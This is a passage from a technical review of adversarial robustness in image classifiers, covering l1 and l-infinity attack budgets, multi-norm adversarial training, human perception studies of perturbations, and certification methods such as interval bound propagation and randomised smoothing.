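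Huang and colleagues attacked networks that play four Atari games: Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. For each game they trained networks with three learning algorithms (DQN, TRPO and A3C), five times each from different random starting weights. They then kept up to three networks that scored within 80% of the best. Each network's input is the last four frames in grey, each 84 by 84 pixels, for a total of 28,224 features. The attacker perturbs this input at every moment with one gradient step, and they measured the average score over ten games.

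In many cases, an l-infinity budget of 0.001, about a quarter of an 8-bit level, cut a network's score by at least half. Huang and colleagues point out that the attacked frames are identical to the originals after conversion to 8 bits. These networks therefore have the fault that Goodfellow, who also co-authored Huang's paper, had described in the precision argument. Rounding the frames to 8 bits before they reach the network would stop this particular attack.

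At the same ε, the l1 attacker did the most harm. This is expected because an l1 ball of radius εd contains the whole l-infinity cube and many points outside it, so a perfect l1 attacker can never do less harm than an l-infinity attacker. At an ε of 0.001, the l1 budget is about 28, enough to switch 28 features from black to white.

In Pong, the attacker used an l1 budget to draw a second ball below the real one, and the network followed the fake ball and lost the point. The mistake is hard to blame entirely on the network, since a person who saw only the attacked frames would also have reason to hesitate. Huang and colleagues recommend the l1 attack only where it doesn't matter whether people notice. They also found that l1 perturbations made for a network trained with one algorithm usually worked almost as well on a network trained with another, presumably because a fake ball would confuse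 any player.

### Where the usual l1 budget of 12 stands

Research on classifiers doesn't follow Huang's rule. On CIFAR-10, with features scaled to [0, 1], changing every feature by 8 levels gives an l1 distance of 96.4, but the usual l1 budget is 12. Matching the volume of the l1 ball to that of the l-infinity ball, as Fawzi and colleagues proposed for l2, would give an l1 budget of about 35.5. An l1 ball of radius 12 has the same volume as an l-infinity ball with a radius of only 2.7 levels.

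An l1 radius of 12 averages almost exactly one 8-bit level per feature. This seems to be a coincidence, because Croce and Hein take the radius from Maini and colleagues and don't derive it from the precision of the files.

*S2O* (2026), which proposes a new form of adversarial training, still tests its CIFAR-10 networks with an l1 budget of 12 in both of its settings. The l-infinity budget is 2/255 in one setting and 8/255 in the other, so even within one paper the ratio between the two budgets is not fixed. Tramèr and Boneh had used an l1 budget of 2000/255, or about 7.8, with an l-infinity budget of 4/255.

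Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, used an ℓ1 budget of 12 only for networks with some ℓ1 training. For ordinary CIFAR-10 networks they used 2 and 4, and at 4 the attacks succeeded on 89% to 97% of the images. On ImageNet, their main budget was 20, which is about a thirtieth of an 8-bit level per feature when spread evenly over an image's 150,528 features.

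### Do l1 attacks need large changes?

The argument against the Manhattan ball is that it permits large changes to individual features, such as switching a few from 0 to 1. Shirian and colleagues tested whether l1 attacks depend on such changes. They kept the total l1 budget but added an l-infinity limit, which caps the change to any single feature, and tightened it in steps from 1 to 2/255.

Ordinary networks remained easy to fool. In all 18 combinations of attack, network and data set, a limit of 32 levels or less preserved at least 95% of the attack's original success. In some cases the limit could be much tighter:

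| Ordinary network | l1 budget | Limit per feature | Success without the limit | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 4 | 16 levels | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 4 | 8 levels | 96.9% | 93.0% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 4 | 2 levels | 97.4% | 98.3% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 20 | 4 levels | 89.0% | 85.0% |

All four rows are for l1-APGD. In the third row, the success rate rises under a tighter limit, which could not happen with a perfect attack. The tighter limit happened to make the search easier. Shirian and colleagues found the same effect on ImageNet, where running the attack five times instead of once halved the gap.

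With inputs scaled to [0, 1], a perturbation that uses its full Manhattan budget of 4 and changes no feature by more than 2 levels (2/255) must change at least 510 features. It also lies inside a very small l-infinity ball. An ordinary network is so fragile that attackers limited by either distance can fool it with the same perturbation, so the choice of distance hardly affects whether the network is judged robust.

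Adversarial training changes this. Against a network trained for l-infinity, l1-APGD kept 95% of its success only when there was no limit on the change to each feature. Training had made the network robust to small changes, so the attack needed large ones. Another l1 attack, SLIDE, kept 95% of its success with a limit of 64 levels per feature on CIFAR-10 and 4 on ImageNet. But on ImageNet, SLIDE fooled the network on only 6% of images without a limit, compared with 21% for l1-APGD.

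Shirian and colleagues also found that attacks succeed less often when their changes are clipped only at the end. When they clipped the finished perturbations to 16 levels, l1-APGD succeeded on 47% of the CIFAR-10 images, and a second attack, FMN, on 4%. When the attacks respected the limit throughout, both succeeded on about 92%. An evaluator who clips a finished perturbation could therefore badly overestimate how much protection the limit gives.

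### Outside the cube of the MNIST network

The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues was an early success for adversarial training. They published it with a challenge to break it by changing each pixel by up to 0.3. Sharma and Chen ignored that limit and used EAD, an attack that minimises a mixture of the l1 distance and the squared l2 distance. They ran EAD on three undefended networks at once, then tested the resulting images on the defended one.

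In Sharma and Chen's tests, EAD at one setting fooled the defended network on 99.6% of 1,000 images. Its perturbations had an average Manhattan size of 57.7, and the largest change to a pixel was almost 1. PGD needed a per-pixel limit of 0.8 to reach a similar 99.9%, and its perturbations had an average Manhattan size of 270.5. The challenge allowed every pixel to change by 0.3, which gives a Manhattan size of 235, so EAD's perturbations were on average about a quarter as large as some that were allowed.

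One attempted fix was to train the network with larger l-infinity budgets. Training worked up to a budget of 0.3. From 0.4 upwards, accuracy was around 11% even on unperturbed digits, about what a network would get by giving every digit the same label. Enlarging the l-infinity ball was therefore not a way to cover sparse changes as well.

Mądry and colleagues had claimed robustness only inside the cube, so the result doesn't refute their claim. It does show that a score inside the cube is a poor guide to robustness outside it. Croce and Hein found the same pattern on CIFAR-10. Two networks with l-infinity training classified about nine in ten unperturbed images correctly, but their robust accuracy was only 4.9% and 8.3% under an l1 budget of 12. Three networks with l2 training kept between 24% and 31% under the same budget.

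### Training against all three distances

Tramèr and Boneh asked whether one network could learn to resist several kinds of attack. Their theorem says that l1 and l-infinity robustness can exclude each other in a simple statistical model, and *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* also has experiments with real images. They tried two ways of training. For each image, the "avg" strategy trains on one attacked copy for every distance, while the "max" strategy trains only on the most harmful copy. These are their MNIST results, in per cent, with the budget in each heading:

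| Trained against | No attack | l-infinity, 0.3 | l1, 10 | l2, 2 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.4 | 0.0 | 12.4 | 8.5 | 0.0 |
| l-infinity | 99.1 | 91.1 | 12.1 | 11.3 | 6.8 |
| l1 | 98.9 | 0.0 | 78.5 | 50.6 | 0.0 |
| l2 | 98.5 | 0.4 | 68.0 | 71.8 | 0.4 |
| All, "avg" | 97.3 | 76.7 | 53.9 | 58.3 | 49.9 |
| All, "max" | 97.2 | 71.7 | 62.6 | 56.0 | 52.4 |

The last column gives union accuracy, the share of images that the network classifies correctly under every attack. Training for l-infinity gave no protection against l1 attacks, with an accuracy of 12.1% compared with 12.4% without adversarial training. Training for l1 also failed to protect against l-infinity attacks. The two combined strategies did far better, but their networks classified only about half the digits correctly under all three attacks. Without a conflict between the distances, one network could have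 matched the best specialist in each column and reached a union accuracy as high as 71.8%.

The conflict was milder on CIFAR-10, where Tramèr and Boneh used budgets of 4/255 for l-infinity and about 7.8 for l1. A network trained for l-infinity had a robust accuracy of 71.0% against l-infinity attacks and 16.4% against l1 attacks. A network trained for l1 had 66.2% against l1 and 53.4% against l-infinity. The "max" strategy reached a union accuracy of 61.1%, about five points below the best one could hope for. These l1 figures predate Croce and Hein's correction, and a stronger attack would probably lower them somewhat.

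Tramèr and Boneh also let the attacker blend the two kinds of perturbation, using part of each budget. This lowered accuracy only slightly, from 61.1% to 58.0%. Blending would have made no difference against a linear classifier, so the networks seem to behave almost linearly near the test images.

### When the gradient misleads the attack

Part of the poor MNIST result comes from masked gradients. A network's gradients are masked when they stop pointing towards the perturbations that would fool it. Gradient-based attacks then fail, even though those perturbations still exist.

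Tramèr and Boneh looked inside the network trained for l-infinity and found that its first layer had learned to apply a threshold. In simplified form, it computes

$$z=\max\big(0,\ \alpha(x-\varepsilon)\big)$$

for a pixel value x, with α positive. Most MNIST pixels are 0. An l-infinity attacker can raise such a pixel to at most ε, where z is still 0, so the perturbation has no effect. This is a genuine defence, and a sensible one for images that are almost black and white.

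An l1 attacker can raise the same pixel to 1, which makes z large. But the pixel starts below the threshold, where a small change has no effect on z, so the gradient is zero and gives PGD no signal to raise the pixel. Tramèr and Boneh therefore added gradient-free attacks, which look for images the network misclassifies and then move them closer to the original. These attacks easily broke the network.

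The networks trained on all three distances learned the same threshold. They appeared to resist l1 and l2 attacks during training because the threshold masked the gradients those attacks relied on. Tramèr and Boneh take this as evidence against a common belief that training on a strong gradient-based attack prevents gradient masking. Oddly, the networks trained only on l1 or only on l2 were truly robust and didn't learn the threshold, although it would have lowered their training loss.

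Croce and Hein give another example, a CIFAR-10 network by Xiao, Zhong and Zheng. Three of Croce and Hein's gradient-based attacks left the network's accuracy between 72% and 79%, almost as high as with no attack. Square Attack, which only queries the network's outputs, reduced it to 20%, so a test with only one kind of attack can easily miss a network's weakness.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

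Training for several distances has improved slowly. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) combines several networks and chooses among them for each input. On CIFAR-100, its union accuracy over l1, l2 and l-infinity is 18.23%, compared with 15.21% for the 2020 method of Maini and colleagues and 15.86% for a newer method. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class version of ImageNet, it reaches 39.65%, about two points above the better of those two methods. *S2O* reports the best union accuracy so far on CIFAR-10 at both pairs of budgets it uses.

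Such papers don't all mean the same thing by "union". *Generalist++* (2025) uses the word for the average of the l2 and l-infinity accuracies. An average can be much higher than the share of inputs classified correctly under every distance. Tramèr and Boneh's l1-trained MNIST network averages 43% accuracy over the three distances, but classifies no test digit correctly under all three.

*Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) also reports average accuracy over the lp attacks, which was between 52.9% and 54.0% for all six ways of training a CIFAR-10 network against several attacks. The paper's own method was near the bottom of that range but did best on unperturbed images. The choice among these methods seems to matter less than the choice of attacks and budgets.

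### What the main benchmark measures

Most published scores for a single distance come from or follow RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests networks with AutoAttack. Its maintainers accept stronger attacks from outside, so a score there can still fall. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares the leaderboard's networks with ordinary ones in four categories:

- CIFAR-10 with an l-infinity budget of 8/255
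- CIFAR-100 with an l-infinity budget of 8/255
- ImageNet with an l-infinity budget of 4/255
- CIFAR-10 with an l2 budget of 0.5

None of the four uses the Manhattan distance. The l-infinity budgets are whole numbers of 8-bit levels, but they are four to eight times as large as the precision argument supports.

For CIFAR-10 under l-infinity, *VanillaBench* gives robust accuracies from 27% to 64%. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists an entry with 66.10%, taken from a March 2026 copy of the leaderboard. Leading networks had already passed 70% by the start of 2025, so neither figure is the record. On ImageNet, *VanillaBench* reports 62.12% for one of the strongest entries, the large network MeanSparse Swin-L, which classifies 78.80% of unperturbed images correctly. The undefended reference network classifies 93.58% of them correctly, so robustness still comes with a considerable loss of accuracy on unperturbed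 images.

The budgets have no common scale, so the similarity between these figures and Croce and Hein's 60% for l1 does not show that the two problems are about equally hard. A slightly larger l1 budget would have given a lower figure. When Croce and Hein reduced the budget from 12 to 8, the same network's robust accuracy rose from 60.3% to 70.6%.

Newer attacks also target models that take both images and text. *LAMP* (2026) finds a single perturbation that works on many images. It fools the model Mantis-CLIP on 71.88% of the questions in one test set, compared with 52% to 57% for four earlier attacks. Like a classifier's robust accuracy, these success rates depend on the distance and the budget, so they can be meaningfully compared across papers only when both match.

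### What to state with a robustness score

Carlini and colleagues advise anyone who proposes a defence to state a threat model that covers what the attacker wants, knows and may change. Without one, they argue, nobody can test the claim, because it is unclear which attacks count against it. A usable claim might read: "At least 60% of CIFAR-10 test images keep their correct label when an attacker who knows the whole network changes each feature by at most 8/255, on a scale from 0 to 1." Leaving out the scale, the budget or the distance would make the 60% meaningless.

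They add that tests should assume the attacker knows how the defence works. A defender may keep a secret only if it is easy to replace and impossible to work out from the network's outputs. Random numbers drawn anew for each input qualify, but a fixed number added to every output doesn't, because an attacker can find it by subtraction. The tests should also include attacks designed for the specific defence. Standard attacks with default settings aren't enough, as the l1 scores before 2021 showed.

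To break a defence's claim, an attack has to stay within the limits stated for the defence, such as l2 changes of up to 1.5. Carlini and colleagues cite Sharma and Chen as an example of work outside the stated limits that was still useful, because it taught people something about the defence without breaking its claim.

They admit that lp balls match real threats poorly, but defend them as a first test, arguing that a network that fails inside such a ball will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions. This argument is reasonable for budgets of several levels but less convincing for very small ones. The Atari networks failed at a quarter of a level, but an attacker who could supply only 8-bit frames couldn't have exploited that.

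### Data that suit l0 or l1 better

Carlini and colleagues prefer l0 to l-infinity for features with only two values. Suppose an input records which of 1,000 words occur in an email, with 1 for present and 0 for absent. Any change to a feature has size 1, so an l-infinity budget below 1 allows no change and a budget of 1 lets the attacker replace the whole email. The l0 distance counts the changed words, which gives a useful scale between these extremes. The Manhattan distance gives the same count, because each changed word adds 1.

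A similar case is a machine with 100 sensors, each reporting a value from 0 to 1, of which up to three may break and report anything. An l-infinity ball that covers these faults must have a radius of 1, so it also covers the failure of all 100 sensors. An l0 budget of 3 describes the faults exactly. An l1 budget of 3 covers them too, but it also allows every sensor to drift by 0.03 at once, which may or may not be realistic. If the sensors round their readings to steps of 0.1, rounding often removes drift that small, and the l1 ball then includes harmless changes for the same reason it does with 8-bit images.

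## Studies of what people see

A robustness test is fair only if every image within the budget still belongs to its original class. It is easy to confuse three claims about a small change: that storage erases it, that people can't see it, and that it leaves the class unchanged. Whether storage erases a change can be calculated, because rounding to 8 bits removes any change smaller than half a level. Testing whether people can see it requires asking them to look for it, and testing whether the class is unchanged requires asking them what the picture shows.

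If storing an image in 8 bits erases a change, that change is also invisible and leaves the image's class the same. But a change can survive storage and still be nearly invisible or leave the class the same. An 8-bit file keeps a one-level change that hardly anyone would notice, and a photograph of a dog can be visibly noisy while everyone still calls it a dog.

### When people disagree about nearby images

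Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) tested the third claim in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*. They asked each online participant to sort 25 small images into ten classes. Each participant saw one of three sets: unaltered images, adversarial images meant to fool only a network, or images meant to mislead people as well, within a similar distance of the originals. The abstract gives 299 participants, but the full text gives 399, with 201 in the l0 study and 99 in each of the other two.

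The table shows how often people chose the original image's class:

| Distance tested | Data | Unaltered | Meant to fool the network | Meant to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l0, under 5% of pixels on average | MNIST | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| l2, 6 | CIFAR-10 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| l-infinity, 0.1 | CIFAR-10 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

For the l0 study, a team member redrew 75 digits by hand, changing as few pixels as possible. For the other two, an attack searched for images that fooled the network, guided by SSIM, a measure of structural similarity to the original. Guiding the search toward high SSIM produced the inconspicuous set, and toward low SSIM the misleading one.

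Sharif and colleagues conclude that closeness in these distances is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. They use the table to show that it isn't sufficient. To show that it isn't necessary, they cite earlier work in which slightly rotating or shifting a picture fooled networks. Their two examples still look like the originals to a person, but at least 3,010 of the 3,072 features changed, the l2 distance was at least 15.83, and the l-infinity distance was at least 0.87.

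The study did not test the Manhattan distance, but some of its figures bound it. No feature can change by more than 1, so the Manhattan distance is never smaller than the square of the l2 distance. The rotated and shifted pictures were therefore at least 250 away from their originals, more than 20 times the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 12. The redrawn digits differed from the originals in about 35 pixels on average, so their Manhattan distance averaged at most about 35. Images can therefore look alike without being close in Manhattan distance either, and on MNIST a budget of 35 isn't small enough to ensure that they look alike. The study doesn't settle whether a budget of 10 would be.

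The l-infinity result needs similar caution because its budget of 0.1 is 25.5 levels, about three times the common 8. The l2 budget of 6 is twelve times the one on the main leaderboard. Sharif and colleagues accept that changes within smaller thresholds might not fool people. They also stress that they showed only that the thresholds permit images people would classify differently, not that earlier published attacks are visible.

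### Class changes that a robust classifier misses

If a perturbation turns a 3 into a 5, the classifier should change its answer, but a network trained to ignore every change within a ball may not. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) argued that networks are too insensitive to some changes that matter, as well as too sensitive to some that don't. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) and *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) looked for changes that matter inside the balls used on MNIST.

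Their l-infinity attack doesn't use a network at all. It takes a digit and searches the training set for an image of another class that looks similar after a small rotation, shift or change of size. It then moves every pixel towards that image by as much as the budget allows. Tramèr and colleagues also edited 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people labelled the results, mixed with unaltered digits, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new class:

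| Change to the digit | Share given a new class |
|---|---|
| A few pixels, automatic | 55% |
| l-infinity 0.3, automatic | 21% |
| l-infinity 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| l-infinity 0.4, automatic | 37% |
| l-infinity 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The 2019 paper reports the rate for the automatic attack at 0.3 as both 21% and 14 images out of 100, so the exact rate is uncertain. The evaluators all agreed on the label for 98 out of 100 unaltered digits.

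An undefended network agreed with people on 33% of the digits that had changed class at 0.3, the usual MNIST budget, while the l-infinity-trained network of Mądry and colleagues agreed on none. There were only about 21 such digits, so 33% is just seven of them, but when Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of networks with growing budgets, the networks with larger budgets also agreed with people less often on the altered digits. They found the same for networks trained under Manhattan budgets of up to 15 and tested on digits with a few changed pixels.

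The problem also affects networks with a certificate, a mathematical proof that the label can't change within the ball. One such network had a proven accuracy of at least 87% at a budget of 0.4. At that budget, it gave the original label on 96% of the 100 automatic images, but its labels matched people's on only 63%. On the hand-made images, they matched on 12%. The proof is correct, but it assumes the original label is right throughout the ball.

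A better distance would avoid this, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding one is as hard as the classification problem. They call a distance aligned with human judgement if every image of the same class is closer to the original than any image of another class. Anyone with such a distance could classify a new image perfectly by giving it the label of its nearest labelled example.

Jacobsen and colleagues also describe a case that separates the first claim from the third. A classifier that rounds every pixel to 0 or 1 before classifying the digit is very robust in l-infinity. But an attacker can take a picture of a 1 and add grey strokes, just below the threshold, that make a person see a 4. Rounding erases the strokes, so the classifier can't distinguish the altered picture from the original. The precision argument for large budgets on MNIST depends on such greys being meaningless,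 but they can change which digit a person sees. This mismatch doesn't arise with ordinary 8-bit images, because the person sees the same 8-bit file that the classifier receives.

### Eight levels on CIFAR-10

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested the third claim on people at the usual budget of 8/255 in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained a network that reached 73.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, a record at the time. The attack succeeded on the other 2,629 test images. Three people and GPT-4, a language model that also accepts images, labelled the attacked versions of those images.

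The researchers called an attacked image valid if two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By that rule, 727 images were invalid, or 7.3% of the test set. In 39% of the invalid images, most people made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had made the image look like another class. In the rest, people could no longer clearly make out any class.

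Bartoldson and colleagues put average human accuracy at 90.46%, assuming that people would label the other 7,371 images correctly. They had separately predicted, by extrapolating from many training runs, that networks would also level off at about 90%. They conclude that a perfect score on this test is impossible.

The 90% figure is rough, partly because all three people belonged to the research team. They also mislabelled more than a tenth of the same pictures before the attack, so the attack didn't cause all their errors. CIFAR-10 pictures are tiny, and the ones that fool a good network are probably among the hardest. On the other hand, the count includes only class changes that the attack found while trying to fool this network. It leaves out any that wouldn't have changed the network's label, which are the failures that the MNIST studies looked for.

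*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) also disputes that a change of 8 levels never alters the class people see. It reports that a lecture audience, shown two attacked images and a short list of classes, chose the network's wrong answers. Two images are very little evidence, and a short list can steer people's choices. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that agreement between people and networks on adversarial images depended heavily on the answer choices, and fell nearly to chance once the experiments controlled for this and similar factors.

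### How small a change people can notice

*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* tested the second claim, invisibility, by letting people increase a perturbation step by step until they could just notice it. Participants saw photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each with 268,203 features, and the analysis covers the 42 people who passed an attention check. This is one of the few studies of human vision that tests the Manhattan distance.

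If people judged changes by one of these distances, every just-noticeable change to a picture would have the same size in it. On the cat, the median participant noticed a change to 288 features in a small central rectangle at 35 levels, and a change to 30,603 features in a larger square at 12 levels. Starting from the first figure, each distance predicts a different threshold for the second:

| Distance | Predicted threshold for the larger square |
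|---|---|
| l1 | 0.33 of a level |
| l2 | 3.4 levels |
| l-infinity | 35 levels |
| Observed | 12 levels |

The number of changed pixels matters to people, as Tanay and Griffin had objected, but much less than the Manhattan distance implies. The Manhattan prediction is too small by a factor of 36, and an 8-bit file couldn't store a change that small. The l-infinity prediction is too large by a factor of about 3. With the panda, the gradient-sign attack on every feature became noticeable at about 4 levels, while scattered dots on 288 features became noticeable at 31. The Manhattan distance again did worst of the three.

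However, no p-norm can exactly match what people see. When the perturbation changed 288 red values in the cat picture, people noticed it at 62 levels if the values were scattered and at 37 if they were around the eyes. The two thresholds would be equal under any p-norm, because p-norms don't depend on position. Among the measures tested, the norm with p = 3 came closest to the human data.

The panda result also suggests that a perturbation of 8 levels is often visible to someone who can compare the picture with the original. Newer studies have mixed results. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), volunteers who saw pairs of face photographs picked out the perturbed one 60.8% of the time at 8 levels and 88.3% at 16, where guessing would give 50%. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*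 (Redgrave and Czajka, 2025) reports that people almost always missed the smallest perturbations tested and detected larger ones only some of the time.

People notice perturbations less when they have no original to compare. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), participants judged 50 images, half of them perturbed, and flagged 27.4% of the perturbed ones when the budget was 8 levels and 42% when it was 16. A second test compared four attacks, all with a budget of 16 levels, by asking participants to pick the 20 most perturbed-looking images out of 40. They picked 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and only about 30% from the remaining two. Perturbations with the same l-infinity budget can therefore differ widely in how visible they are.

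Only one of these recent studies used human judgment to set a Manhattan (l1) budget. In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), six election-security experts looked at physical adversarial examples and voted on the noise levels they considered imperceptible, choosing 16/255 for l-infinity, 20 for l1 and 2 for l2. This is a practical way to choose budgets for one study, but a vote by six people on one kind of image doesn't show that noise at the three budgets is equally hard to see.

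### Changes that influence people without changing the class

A change to an image can affect people even if they would never mention it. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed people two versions of the same photograph, such as one of an omelette. An attack on a group of networks had pushed one version towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Participants chose which version looked more like a cat, with no time limit. In other blocks they chose the more truck-like version, so always picking the noisier picture wouldn't have helped them.

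When images were changed by at most 2 levels, 389 participants made the choice predicted by the attack 52% of the time, a small but statistically reliable effect. A network that wasn't used to make the images made the predicted choice 85.3% of the time. The effect on people grew as the maximum change rose to 16 levels.

A change of two levels can therefore affect what a person sees. But people made few mistakes even at 16 levels when Veerabadran and colleagues asked them what single pictures showed. The class had stayed the same, while networks often change their answer completely on such pictures. The 727 invalid images on CIFAR-10 seem to conflict with this result, but those were only 32 by 32 pixels and were made by attacking a network trained to be robust. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks on such networks misled people more easily.

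### A minimum requirement

Many researchers never claimed that the l-infinity ball describes human vision. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* surveyed 27 highly cited papers that used p-norms in attacks and found that about half did so because other papers had.

A better argument for the l-infinity ball treats it as a minimum requirement. If a set of changes leaves the class alone, a good classifier should keep its label under all of them, whether or not people can see them. The l-infinity ball is convenient to check because attacks can search it easily. Jacobsen and colleagues accept that building classifiers robust in this sense is "a useful benchmark task", although their own results show how it can go wrong. *RAID* (2025), a data set for testing detectors of AI-generated images, similarly describes its perturbations of 16 and 32 levels as bounded worst cases and doesn't call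 any of its perturbations imperceptible.

This defence depends only on the third claim. Visible noise doesn't refute it. Rotated pictures don't either, because a minimum requirement needn't cover every harmless change. Class changes inside the ball count against it, and on MNIST at a radius of 0.4 they are common enough to make the score misleading. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8 levels, they seem to affect a minority of images, which testers can remove. When Bartoldson and colleagues removed 727 such images, the network's robust accuracy rose from 73.71% to 79.49%.

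A small Manhattan ball could also serve as a minimum requirement if its radius were too small to allow redrawing the object. On MNIST that is a tight limit, because Tramèr and colleagues turned a 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels, a Manhattan distance of at most 20.

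## Certificates of robustness for each region

Even if every attack tried within a ball fails, the ball may still contain an adversarial example. A certificate rules this out by proving that no input in the ball changes the label. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly and for which the proof succeeds. The true robust accuracy is at least the certified accuracy and at most the accuracy under attack, because a proof can fail on an image that has no adversarial example nearby, and an attack can miss an adversarial example that exists.

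In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) treat robustness and provability as independent properties. A network may resist every perturbation even if nobody can prove it. Conversely, a simple formula gives an input's distance to a linear classifier's threshold, but that distance may be tiny. They add that a certificate proves that a label is stable, not that it is correct, since a classifier can be confidently wrong throughout the ball.

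A complete verifier always finds either a proof or a counterexample. This task is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so every known complete verifier can become too slow to use on large ones. Most methods instead calculate a bound on the worst case, which is faster to compute, and accept that some robust images will fail the test. How easy it is to find a good bound depends on the shape of the ball.

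### Intervals and the cube

Interval bound propagation sends a range of values through the network instead of a single value. Take a network with two features, two hidden units and one score:

$$h_1=\max(0,\,x_1-x_2)\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,x_1+x_2-0.8)\qquad s=2h_1-h_2$$

The network outputs "cat" if s is positive. For the input (0.6, 0.3), h₁ is 0.3, h₂ is 0.1 and the score is 0.5. With an l-infinity budget of 0.05, the calculation goes as follows:

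1. The first feature lies between 0.55 and 0.65, and the second between 0.25 and 0.35.
2. h₁ is smallest when the first feature is lowest and the second highest, so it lies between 0.2 and 0.4. By the same reasoning, h₂ lies between 0 and 0.2.
3. The score is at least 2 × 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.2. This is positive, so the label is "cat" throughout the cube.

With a budget of 0.1, h₁ may be as low as 0.1 and h₂ as high as 0.3, which gives a lower bound of −0.1 on the score. The proof fails even though the network is robust, since the lowest score in the cube is 0.1. The bound combines the lowest h₁, which requires a first feature of 0.5, with the highest h₂, which requires a first feature of 0.7. Intervals don't record that both units depend on the same feature, and in a deep network this slack can build up from layer to layer.

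Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) acknowledge in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* that the interval bound can be loose for general networks, but they show that training a network on a loss calculated from the intervals makes the bound tight for that network.

The method suits the l-infinity ball because that ball is a cube, which one interval per feature describes exactly. Intervals fit the Manhattan ball poorly because, within a radius of 12, any single feature can take any value between 0 and 1, so the 3,072 intervals for a CIFAR-10 picture would together contain every possible image. The dual-norm formula improves the first layer's bounds by giving the exact range of each hidden unit. The bounds for later layers, however, still include cases where the attacker uses the full radius against every hidden unit at once.

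### What the l-infinity proofs achieve

*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) lists these CIFAR-10 results for interval bound propagation (IBP) and two training methods that build on it, SABR and STAPS:

| Training method | l-infinity budget | Unperturbed images | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAPS | 2 levels | 79.8% | 65.9% | 62.7% |
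| SABR | 2 levels | 79.5% | 65.8% | 62.6% |
| SABR | 8 levels | 52.0% | 35.7% | 35.3% |
| IBP | 8 levels | 48.9% | 35.4% | 35.3% |

At a budget of 8 levels, certified accuracy and accuracy under attack differ by at most 0.4 percentage points, so loose bounds can't explain the low certified scores. The networks themselves are weak and misclassify about half of the unperturbed images. The best adversarially trained networks have more than 70% accuracy under attack at the same budget, but without a certificate.

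Lipschitz-based methods hold the record on CIFAR-10 at 8 levels, ahead of the 35.3%, according to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026). A Lipschitz constant limits how much a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. These methods build every layer with a known limit and multiply the limits to get one for the whole network. A single run of the network then gives a certificate, because the limit prevents a small change in the input from erasing a large lead for the winning score.

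The usual budget is smaller for larger pictures. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) uses 2 and 8 levels on CIFAR-10 but only one level on TinyImageNet, a version of ImageNet with 200 classes and 64-by-64-pixel pictures. The precision argument supports a budget of one level, although the choice probably has more to do with the difficulty of proving robustness at larger budgets. Even at these sizes, complete verification takes powerful hardware. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) used a cluster with four H100 graphics processors in each machine.

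### A certificate for the Manhattan distance

Randomised smoothing turns any classifier into one with a certificate of robustness. It runs the original "base" classifier on many noisy copies of an image and outputs the most common label. If the noise is strong enough that two nearby images usually produce similar copies, the base classifier must assign each label about as often for one image as for the other.

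Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for ℓ1 Certified Robustness*, designed noise suited to the Manhattan distance. For each feature, they draw a random threshold between 0 and 2λ, where λ sets the strength of the noise and is at least 0.5 in the simple version. A threshold below 1 splits the range from 0 to 1 into two parts, and the noise replaces the feature with the midpoint of the part it falls in. If the threshold is above 1, the noise replaces the feature with 0.5, whatever its original value.

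Suppose an attacker changes one feature from 0.3 to 0.5. The copy changes only if the threshold falls between those two values, which has a probability of 0.2/(2λ). With several changed features, the probability that any part of the copy changes is at most the sum of the separate probabilities. That sum is the Manhattan distance divided by 2λ. If p(x) is the share of copies of x that get a particular label, then

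$$|p(x)-p(x')|\le\frac{\|x-x'\|_1}{2\lambda}$$

The leading label can lose at most this share, and the runner-up can gain at most as much, so a label ahead by g stays ahead within a Manhattan distance of λg. With λ = 6, a label that wins 80% of the votes against 10% for the runner-up stays ahead up to a distance of 4.2. An attacker could therefore switch any four features from 0 to 1 without changing the predicted label.

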